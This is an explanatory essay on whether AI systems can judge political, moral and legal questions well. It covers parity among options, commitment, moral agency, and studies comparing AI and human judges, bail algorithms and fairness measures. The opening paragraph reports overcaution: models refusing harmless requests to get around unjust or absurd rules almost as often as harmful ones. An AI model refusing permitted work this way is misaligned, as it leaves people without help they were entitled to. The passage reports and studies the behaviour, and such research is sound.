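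Lazar's group has studied a different political skill, recognising when a rule doesn't deserve obedience. They asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, in cases where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that models should refuse. OpenAI's models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same rate, and xAI's Grok tended to help with both. Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart, though they also refused some people they should have helped. Lazar blames the way developers train models to follow rules, and thinks the models are capable of better.

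## Whether judging well takes someone who cares and can commit

Some philosophers would deny that a machine could judge well even if its answers to moral cases were as good as anyone's. They think judgement depends on who is deciding, and a machine has no life of its own to commit and no feelings about what happens to anyone. This could mean that a machine will make worse decisions than people, or that its decisions will be just as good but lack something else people value.

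### Options on a par

In *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang starts from choices in which each option is better in some ways and neither is better overall. She says two such options may be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Most people assume that they must be equally good.

Her evidence is the *small-improvement argument*. Bryce Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out using her example of someone who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about which is tastier:

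1. The pie is neither tastier nor less tasty than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is tastier than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream is still not tastier than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, adding cream would make the pie tastier than the sorbet. By step 3 it doesn't, so they are not equally tasty.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equal to it.

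Suppose the council thinks closing the north clinic is neither better nor worse than shortening the hours at both clinics. A donor then offers to pay for one extra evening session a month if the town shortens the hours. This improves the second option, and would settle the matter if the two had been equal, but few councillors would think it did.

One objection is that the councillors don't know enough to see which plan is better. Chang avoids this objection by using desserts as an example, because people who have tasted both can hardly be wrong about which they find tastier. But nobody has that kind of authority about what 13,000 people would lose, so it is harder to show that political options are on a par.

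Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that some choices would stay hard even with full information. His example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. The student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, and still find neither option better. Wang notes that a minority of philosophers think such choices are hard only because the person choosing doesn't know enough. If they are right, every hard choice has a best answer, and a machine that knew more than people might find it.

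### Why a single number fails

A computer that ranks options usually gives each one a number, its *utility*. Call the shorter hours A, the shorter hours with the extra session A+, and the closure of the north clinic B. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Since neither A nor B is better,

*u*(A) = *u*(B).

A+ is better than A, so

*u*(A+) > *u*(A) = *u*(B),

which makes A+ better than B. But the council doesn't think A+ is better than B, and no choice of numbers can avoid the contradiction.

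Goodman concludes that machine learning has a hard limit. Every machine learning system learns by increasing or reducing a single number, which has to sum up everything good and bad about a result. If options are on a par, no number can do this. He therefore rejects the stated aim of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He also thinks a machine can't learn all of a person's values by watching their choices, because people form some of their values as they choose.

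Goodman's argument works against systems that choose by ranking options on one scale. Wang gives the example of driverless cars, which typically pick a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and other aims. But the number used to train a system doesn't have to be a score for the options. A language model's training penalty, for example, measures how well it predicts text. Developers could train a system to label pairs of plans "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par", and penalise it for each wrong label. The system could then learn to answer "on a par" even though its training used a single number.

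Wang accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts that anyone could collect the labels. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, they may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or started out undecided and come to prefer it. A record of their choices looks the same in all three cases. Asking them might not help, because few people can reliably tell parity from indifference or uncertainty.

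### How a machine could find a choice hard

Wang suggests giving a system several scoring formulas with slightly different weights, and letting it prefer an option only if all the formulas agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

Suppose the town scores each plan on health and fairness, and reasonable people could give health 40% to 60% of the weight and fairness the rest.

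| Plan | Health | Fairness | Total with health at 40% | Total with health at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the north clinic | 80 | 60 | 68 | 72 |
| Shorter hours at both | 60 | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| Shorter hours, extra session monthly | 62 | 82 | 74 | 70 |
| Shorter hours, extra session weekly | 65 | 85 | 77 | 73 |

Adding a monthly session raises the score of the shorter hours under both formulas, but closing the north clinic still scores higher when health counts for 60%. The system therefore ranks neither option above the other, as in the small-improvement argument. A weekly session improves the shorter hours enough that they score higher than closing the clinic under both formulas. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and someone would still have to choose the range of weights, which is a value judgement.

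A simpler method is to discard every option that another option beats on all counts and let people choose among the rest. Wang cites a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that did this with hundreds of simulated policies for distributing donated livers in the United States, comparing them on total deaths, differences in access between regions, and how far the organs had to travel. The researchers left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers. But this method doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. If one option prevented a genocide and the other provided a piece of cake, it would keep both, since the first provides no cake.

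Researchers can also let people say they are undecided. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who have several priorities that can conflict. People may be undecided because they are torn, as between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, or because they don't care, as between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. If a survey forces them to choose, both kinds of indecision look like preferences. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided often considerably reduced the number of questions a system needed to learn what they valued.

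Chang would not accept that any of this captures parity, because she distinguishes parity from incomplete preferences. In practice, the two differ in what someone should do after finding that neither option is better.

### Choosing by commitment

Chang answers that people can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her example of someone choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry, none of whom is a better partner than the others. By committing to Harry, that person makes him the best one to spend their life with. They could also drift into living with Harry without committing to him. Chang says a machine may be able to predict which commitment someone would make but can't make it for them.

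A council could similarly commit the town to being a place where people can grow old in their own homes. This would give the council a new reason to keep the south clinic, and reasons for later decisions about buses and housing. A machine could draft the commitment and work out what it would cost, but the town would not be committed until its residents or their representatives adopted it.

Goodman applies the idea to hiring software, whose designers have to choose a definition of fairness. One definition requires the software to recommend the same share of good male candidates as of good female candidates. Another requires it to recommend the same share of all men as of all women. Many such definitions are incompatible in practice. Goodman thinks they are on a par and that only people can therefore commit to one. Goodman writes that leaving the choice to AI is "not only impossible, it is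 unconscionable".

A conflict between two definitions doesn't prove they are on a par, since one could be better for hiring and the other for lending. Goodman also accepts that once people have committed to a definition, they can build it into an AI system. So even if he is right, people could commit to a definition and leave thousands of individual decisions to the system.

Wang thinks that a machine could make its own commitments only if it could change its objectives through deliberation, and that no known technology lets AI do this the way people do. He is also unsure whether anyone should build such a system, because it might adopt harmful objectives.

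### What is lost if the machine picks

Chang doesn't think the machine's choice would necessarily be bad. In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compares relying on AI to letting well-meaning parents choose your career. If medicine and philosophy are on a par for you, becoming a doctor because your parents said so isn't a mistake, but you have given up the chance to decide what kind of person to be.

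She also says that forcing a ranking on such options distorts values, and that doing it on a large scale amounts to misalignment between AI and people. This is a stronger objection. Suppose that 300 towns must each close a clinic that mainly serves the young or one that mainly serves the old, that the options are on a par in every town, and that all the towns use a system that slightly favours the young. No town makes a wrong choice, but the 300 choices together are worse than any one alone, because the old lose a clinic every time. Flanigan and Si call a priority *inseparable* if what it requires in one case depends on what happens in others, as with not burdening one group too heavily.

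Tossing a coin in each town would spread the closures more evenly. Chang allows coin tosses when people are uncertain, when the options can't be compared, or when the question is vague. Chang doesn't allow them when the options are on a par, unless there is an outside reason, such as saving time. Wang thinks whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on the stakes. It is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often seems wrong for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced.

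Tossing a coin each time a choice comes up can also lead to a worse plan. The town might start with the shorter hours and the extra monthly session, toss a coin, and switch to closing the north clinic, which is on a par with that plan. A year later it might toss again and switch to the shorter hours without the session. Each switch was between options on a par, but the final plan is worse than the first. A machine or a council can prevent this by keeping a list of the plans it has given up and refusing any plan worse than one of them.

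Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that what looks like parity is vagueness. "Better overall" may have no exact boundary, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. When a concept is vague, someone can reasonably draw a line, as the law does when it sets adulthood at 18. If Broome is right, a machine with fixed weights is only drawing such a line. People could still object to a software company drawing it for them, but they couldn't object that the machine had compared the options incorrectly.

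Chang would prefer machines to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to build systems that do this. In recruitment, for example, the software would flag two candidates who were on a par, and the hiring committee would decide which values mattered most for the job. The project was planned for a year and used simplified models. Wang points out that a driverless car can't keep handing control back to its driver, but a council usually has weeks to decide. A machine that narrowed twelve plans to two and explained why neither was better would do most of the council's work.

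### Reckoning and judgement

People commit to things they care about, and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thinks today's AI systems don't care about anything. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgement*. Reckoning is manipulating representations, such as numbers or sentences, without a commitment to representing the world correctly. Judgement requires that commitment. Someone who judges can tell a thing from its description and the actual from the merely possible, and cares about the difference because something is at stake. He thinks no current approach to AI leads to judgement, though he doesn't say that only humans could ever judge.

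This difference could affect decisions. Suppose a planning file lists the north clinic as having a working lift. A planner who cares whether patients can get upstairs might ring the clinic to check, while a system that only reckons might rely on the file. But developers can train a system to check. Researchers could put outdated entries in planning files and compare how often people and AI systems check the ones that matter. If the AI systems checked them as often as people did, Cantwell Smith could still say that the systems didn't care, but the patients would be no worse off.

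People's ability to exercise judgement isn't enough to show that they should make the decision. We would also need to know how often they exercise it, and whether their failures do more harm than a machine's. Cantwell Smith doesn't explain how to tell which tasks require judgement. A utilitarian might say that choosing a clinic requires only reckoning, if the forecasts are good.

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks identifies a more specific ability that machines may lack. People can step back from their own motives and ask whether it would be good to act on them. A system built only to minimise hospital admissions can work out which plan would minimise them, but it can't judge whether that is the right aim. Having the machine learn its aims from people doesn't solve the problem, because people have collectively preferred terrible things, such as keeping others in subservient roles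 because of their race or sex. A machine that efficiently satisfied those preferences would make very bad decisions.

Sparks sees no reason why a machine could never have this ability. Language models can already generate questions about whether minimising admissions is the right aim. The harder test is whether a system would recommend a different plan if it concluded that the aim was wrong.

### Acting for the right reasons

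Besides their argument about codifiability, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that anyone who decides to kill must do so for the right reasons. This would count against autonomous weapons even if they never made a mistake. They imagine a soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but out of racial hatred. Most people would be uneasy about an army that knowingly sent him to fight. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopath, who isn't moved by moral reasons at all.

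They think this objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept, for example, that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be morally better than an ordinary one. But the new landmine would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, a problem ordinary landmines don't have.

Motives matter in civilian decisions too. Suppose a councillor votes to keep the south clinic open because her brother owns the building. The patients keep their clinic, but residents can still object, partly because she would vote against them if her brother's interests changed. A machine has no relatives to favour, and the town can test whether its recommendations change when the patients' needs do. If it passes, that worry about motives mostly disappears. Some residents may still want the decision made by someone who cares about them,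 however well the machine does on such tests.

### Feeling, understanding and moral agency

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel anything. The title refers to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are just like people but have no experiences. Véliz thinks nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. She concludes that an algorithm's "values" are only items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance, and that it can't act for moral reasons because it can't value anything.

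But a zombie councillor would, by definition, vote exactly as a conscious one would. So the thought experiment can't show that good decisions require feeling, though it may show that deserving praise or blame requires it. Véliz could reply that real algorithms are not perfect copies of people and will misjudge pain because they don't experience it. Researchers can test that claim by checking whether machines make more mistakes in decisions where suffering matters most.

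In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Jen Semler argues that moral agents don't have to be conscious. Moral agency requires abilities that include acting intentionally, having moral concepts, and understanding and responding to moral reasons, and she argues that each is possible without experience. For example, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, and a teacher can want a marker to write on the board without any particular feeling of wanting it. Concepts such as equality and democracy don't seem to require feelings either.

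Pain is a harder case, because the concept is closely tied to the experience. But people also have to judge suffering they have never felt. A 40-year-old planner who has never been afraid of falling learns about that fear from older people, and a language model can learn from what they have written. The planner has the advantage of having been afraid of other things, though how much this helps is an empirical question. Semler claims only that a lack of consciousness wouldn't rule out moral agency, not that today's AI systems are moral agents.

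She also mentions companies, which some philosophers regard as moral agents although a company has no experiences of its own. The same could apply to a council. Defenders of the consciousness requirement can answer that companies and councils consist of conscious people, and an AI system does not.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and acts on them, while a full one also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Their example of a crude explicit agent is a driverless car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. They think that more general explicit agents are possible without consciousness. If so, an AI system could weigh the interests of clinic users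 without being a full ethical agent.

In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same situation. He also thinks the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. When a widow tells another widow that grief gets easier, her words carry a weight they would not have coming from a chatbot.

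This is a good argument against relying on machines for comfort or for advice about how to live. It applies less well to the clinics, because who is speaking doesn't affect whether north or south users would lose more. But it does matter for how the town announces the decision. South users may find it easier to accept a closure from a councillor who lives nearby and will also lose her doctor than from a machine, which has nothing to lose.

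### Seven differences between people and language models

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argue that language models can give the same answers as people without judging in the same way, and they list seven differences.

| Difference | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
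| Grounding | Start from what they perceive of the world and other people | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make sense of whole situations | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Remember events and have an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no goals of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
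| Metacognition | Notice their uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Cannot do either |
| Value | Have an identity, moral values and something at stake | Predict which words are likely |

Some of these differences should lead to worse decisions, so they can be checked against results. The claim about metacognition looks wrong, at least about what AI systems can do. The best AI forecasters now roughly match professional human forecasters, which requires being less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. The claim about causes has more support, since AI systems seem to do worse at predicting what would happen if someone took a particular action.

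Grounding matters if a model reads only the transcript of a public meeting, because the transcript leaves out people's faces and tones of voice. A planner who attended the meeting would have an advantage over the model, but one who only read the transcript would miss the same things.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the trouble would remain even if the answers were accurate. They use *Epistemia* to mean a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, and people feel that they know something without having judged it themselves. A council that adopts a good recommendation this way still gets a good decision, but the councillors may be unable to defend it to residents and less likely to notice when a later recommendation is wrong. Their own judgement may also get worse from lack of use, even if the machine's decisions are no worse than theirs.

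### Minds and societies as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that machines can't reach human-level intelligence. Computers can only run mathematical models, they argue, so a machine with that intelligence would need an adequate model of how people think. But human minds and societies are *complex systems*, which Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can model well enough.

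In a complex system, the parts and their interactions keep changing, small differences can have large effects, and the same event can have different results in different contexts. The past is also not a representative sample of the future, and collecting more old data wouldn't solve that problem. A town could collect data on every clinic closure of the past thirty years, but most of those closures happened before patients could see a doctor by video.

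The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, a machine has to be able to judge, but engineers don't need to model the human brain to build one, just as they didn't need to copy birds to build aeroplanes. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that judgement itself is too complex to model, because sensible responses to human situations vary without limit. The dispute is then about whether a system can learn to do something that nobody knows how to describe mathematically.

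The evidence on language suggests that AI can judge well. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. Yet Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who are very sceptical about machine judgement, write that leading language models now routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Formosa and Ryan similarly point out that machines learned to play the board game Go like experts, even though people could not write down how to do it.

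Complexity also limits people. A council has no adequate model of its town, and its members remember the same thirty years of closures. To show that machines will decide worse, Landgrebe and Smith would need evidence that people cope better when circumstances change. AI results in forecasting contests are some evidence that people don't, because the questions are about new events, but most of them resolve within months. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is more plausible when the question is how closing the south clinic would change the town over twenty years, though people have no good record of predicting that either.

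## Applying rules to individual people

The town in the clinic case offers taxis to anyone who "cannot reasonably travel", and somebody has to decide whether that covers a 70-year-old man who drives only by day. Courts constantly apply general rules to individuals in this way. Court cases also allow the closest comparison between human and machine judgement, because researchers can give judges and AI systems the same case file and change one detail at a time.

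### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same question. Someone who only followed the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

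The defendant's characteristics strongly affected the federal judges' decisions, while weak precedent had no detectable effect, according to a summary that Bownds (2017) reprints in *Decision-making*. In contrast, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how the defendant was portrayed, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran therefore call it a *formalist*, a judge who decides by the stated rule alone, without regard to sympathy or wider consequences.

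The other case concerned a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to it. They varied three factors:

- The court sat in Wyoming or in South Dakota.
- The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- Either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party.

The location of the court matters because the two states choose between laws differently. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is usually the parties' home state if they share one.

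Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy made a difference. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to cap the damages. In a summary for a legal blog, which Lutzi (2023) posted as *Law Matters*, they mentioned some bias in favour of plaintiffs and wrote that judges who should have applied the looser standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident.

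In 2026 Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct answer every time under both the rule and the standard, regardless of which party was more sympathetic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no mistakes.

Both models got the highest possible score on this test, but the test is narrow. Which state's law applies is a technical question, and federal judges usually have clerks to research such questions. Posner and Saran also counted every departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledged that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion it allows.

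### Accuracy or a lack of discretion

Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more closely made the AI a better or worse judge. They think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

The case for formalism is that rules exist partly to limit what a decision-maker can consider. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, argues that the language of a rule can restrict a decision-maker and sometimes should. If judges go easier on defendants they like, someone who makes a bad impression gets a harsher result for the same act. Judges can also be influenced by things that have nothing to do with the case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites a finding that parole boards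 become less generous until their next meal break, though other researchers dispute it.

Posner disagreed in his April 2026 Ryerson Lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that AI systems learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, without access to what actually moved the judges who wrote them. If experienced judges depart from rules and beginners don't, judges may learn to do so partly through experience.

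The comparison with students is suggestive, but it doesn't show that sympathy improves decisions, because experience can teach bad habits as well as good ones. The car accident case also fits Posner's explanation poorly, because the judges departed from the law without favouring the more sympathetic party. They may have felt that anyone badly hurt deserves full compensation, or they may have got a difficult technical question wrong. To tell wisdom from error, researchers would need some cases in which following the rule produces a result that most people find unjust even after careful thought, and some in which it doesn't. A wise judge would depart from the rule mainly in the first kind.

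Posner also objects that an AI system's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but he says the same of the reasons human judges give in their opinions.

### Telling a model to be less formalist

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the AI model Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, describes these attempts and concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture.

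*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. So they could depart from a rule, but they didn't balance law against justice as people did. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them apply the law somewhat less strictly, but they remained far more rigid than people.

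This would be a serious fault in a town official. An official who denied the 70-year-old man a taxi because he has a driving licence would be too rigid, and one who gave taxis to anyone with a sad story would soon run out of money. *JusticeAxis* (2026) measures both kinds of mistake in newer models by checking whether each judgment is closest to the correct answer, to one that applies the rule too rigidly, or to one that uses discretion without a legal basis.

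| Model | Closest to correct | Too rigid | Discretion without basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

GPT-5.6 did best, at about 94%. The commercial models make mistakes fairly rarely, but when they do, they still lean towards rigidity, which fits the earlier findings. The three models with downloadable weights more often made the opposite mistake. These scores measure only agreement with the benchmark's answers, but they make it hard to argue that language models are inherently formalist.

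### The words of a rule and its purpose

A decision-maker can also follow a rule's purpose, instead of going by its words or by sympathy. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing its customers. If it follows that purpose, it will admit a blind man's well-trained guide dog and turn away a noisy pet parrot, even though the rule as written bans only the dog.

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whether someone had broken the rule in cases like these. Some of the cases had been on the internet for years, so the models might have memorised people's answers. The researchers wrote the others after the models' training data ended.

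The words and the purpose both affected how people and every model judged the old and new cases. In the new cases, people gave slightly less weight to the words, which the researchers hadn't expected. All four models shifted in the same direction, which memorised answers could hardly explain. In further experiments, which brought the total to 13 models, changing the instructions or the rating scale made little difference to how much the words and the purpose counted.

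This limits what we can conclude from the war-crimes appeal. Models can look past the wording of a rule to the reason for it. GPT-4o ignored the defendant's good character, but the precedent's purpose had nothing to do with character. A system like that might well give the man of 70 a taxi for an appointment on a winter evening, because the scheme is meant to get people to the clinic. It might well also refuse one to a charming man who can drive at night. Many people would say that both decisions were right.

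The models' answers also varied less than people's. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, averaged 1.16 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4o. *Generative Gap Filling* likewise found much more disagreement among people than among models.

However, AI models can disagree almost completely on a question that divides legal thinkers. The theory of *efficient breach* holds that someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along, provided that they can fully compensate the other side. Others think that people should keep their promises. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with five AI systems and 158,388 decisions. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. A court or company that picks one of these systems also picks a view of when it is right to break a contract, possibly without knowing it.

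### Legal knowledge and legal judgement

AI systems do very well on questions about what the law is. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

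Writing a judgment is harder. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that Poland uses to select members of its National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment on a case. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model called Bielik scored satisfactorily on the questions, but none passed the written part. Their judgments cited the wrong provisions, contained invented material and were weakly argued. The official examiners marked the judgments, which makes this a better test than one marked against a standard the researchers devised themselves. But the models date from 2025, and newer models with better search tools might avoid wrong citations.

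Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model was given the facts and had to write an assessment, including whether the state had violated the right. Three senior law students compared its assessments with the court's. The court reasons in four steps, ending with whether the interference was proportionate to its aim. GPT-5.4 nearly always included all four, and the students rated its treatment of them between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the instructions. Raina and colleagues still consider the analyses shallow, though complete in structure.

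Its predictions were less impressive. The court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would have been 77% accurate. GPT-5.4 matched that figure with two sets of instructions and beat it by one case with the third. The instructions that produced the best-rated reasoning did not produce the most accurate predictions. With so few cases, the accuracy figures are weak evidence either way. The model also had an easier job than the court in one respect, because it received facts the judges had already established after hearing both sides. The test therefore left out deciding which witnesses to believe, which is a large part of judging.

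### Bail and the people nobody released

US judges deciding whether to release someone before trial must largely predict whether that person will flee or commit a crime. Statistical formulas have a long record of beating professionals at such predictions. In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, Sunstein said that using algorithms instead of judges could reduce crime considerably with the same number of people in jail. Judges may give too much weight to the current charge and, for example, release someone with a serious criminal record who was arrested for shoplifting. Sunstein cited a study by Crystal Yang in which only 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm.

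It is hard to compare judges with an algorithm because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants look the same on paper. A judge releases 60 and jails the other 40 after noticing in court that they have nobody to vouch for them. Six of the 60 (10%) commit crimes. An analyst who sees only the paperwork would expect the same rate among the 40, or four more crimes if the judge had released them too. But if their true rate was 40%, there would have been 16.

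The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution in a large study of bail decisions in New York City. Some judges are stricter than others although they receive similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 90 of them commit crimes, while a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000 and 75 do. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick the 100 of the lenient judge's 900 that it rates as riskiest. Because all 900 were released, researchers know how they behaved and don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If 30 of those 100 committed crimes, jailing the 100 would have left 60 crimes among 800 released people, compared with 75 for the strict judge.

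Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 40% fewer people without increasing crime. In their main analysis, "crime" mostly meant failing to appear in court. The comparison between judges also works best for deciding whom else to jail, because estimating the effect of releasing people whom even lenient judges jail takes further assumptions.

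A judge may care about more than the risk of crime. A defendant who is the only carer for two small children might be slightly more likely to commit a crime than another defendant and still have a better claim to be at home. An algorithm that predicts crime better than the judge therefore does not necessarily make a better decision about this defendant, unless crime is all that counts.

### Two groups and one risk score

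Someone also has to decide what it means for such an algorithm to be fair. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi quote the scholar Ben Green's conclusion that no algorithm can satisfy every desirable mathematical definition of fairness.

Suppose a tool flags defendants as likely to reoffend. Three measures describe its mistakes:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who would in fact reoffend.
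- The *miss rate* is the share of people who would reoffend but whom the tool doesn't flag.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

The tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 300 people, so it treats them alike on these two measures. But the *base rate*, the share who would reoffend, is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

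| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Flagged and would reoffend | 105 | 63 |
| Flagged but would not reoffend | 70 | 42 |
| Would not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| False-positive rate | 70/150 = 47% | 42/210 = 20% |

A person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in group B. In general, with base rate *p*, precision *v* and miss rate *m*,

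false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone. This is true regardless of intentions, and it applies equally to a human judge whose decisions have the same precision and miss rate for both groups.

The town could require a false-positive rate of 20% for both groups. If it also kept the precision at 0.6, the tool could flag only 75 people in group A, 45 of them correctly. It would then miss 105 of the 150 who would reoffend, or 70%, compared with 30% in group B. If most of the victims of those reoffenders also live among group A, that group would get fewer wrongful flags but less protection from crime.

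Each measure matters most to different people. Equal precision lets a judge read a flag the same way whichever group the defendant belongs to. Equal false-positive rates protect people who would not have reoffended. Equal miss rates matter to future victims. Arithmetic can show the trade-offs between the measures but not whose interests should give way, so choosing between them is a value judgement. Even the base rates may depend on a value judgement, because nobody observes reoffending directly and somebody has to decide whether to count arrests, charges or convictions. If police patrol group A's streets more heavily, for example, its arrest figures will be higher for the same behaviour.

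### The objection from awful humans

Solove and Matsumi think defenders of algorithms rely too much on what they call the Awful Human Argument, the claim that machines must decide better because people decide so badly. They answer that machines decide differently, and that using them changes what the decision is about.

Solove and Matsumi argue that automated decisions give more weight to information that fits into numbers. When a sentencing tool predicts the risk of reoffending, judges and critics discuss whether the prediction is accurate. They pay less attention to how much that risk should count in the sentence, which depends on what punishment is for. Solove and Matsumi also say that machines are good at consistency but have difficulty when there are good reasons to be inconsistent. In college admissions, for example, the most consistent method would be to look only at grades and test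 scores, but a good admissions office also makes exceptions for unusual applicants and tries to balance the class.

The complaint about numbers applies much more to risk scores than to language models, which can read a probation officer's report or an employer's letter. Solove and Matsumi wrote in 2024 that machines could not incorporate moral or value judgements into decisions. The experiments on words and purpose are evidence against that, at least for the answers machines give. Their point about exceptions has more support, because Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law rarely made the exceptions that people did.

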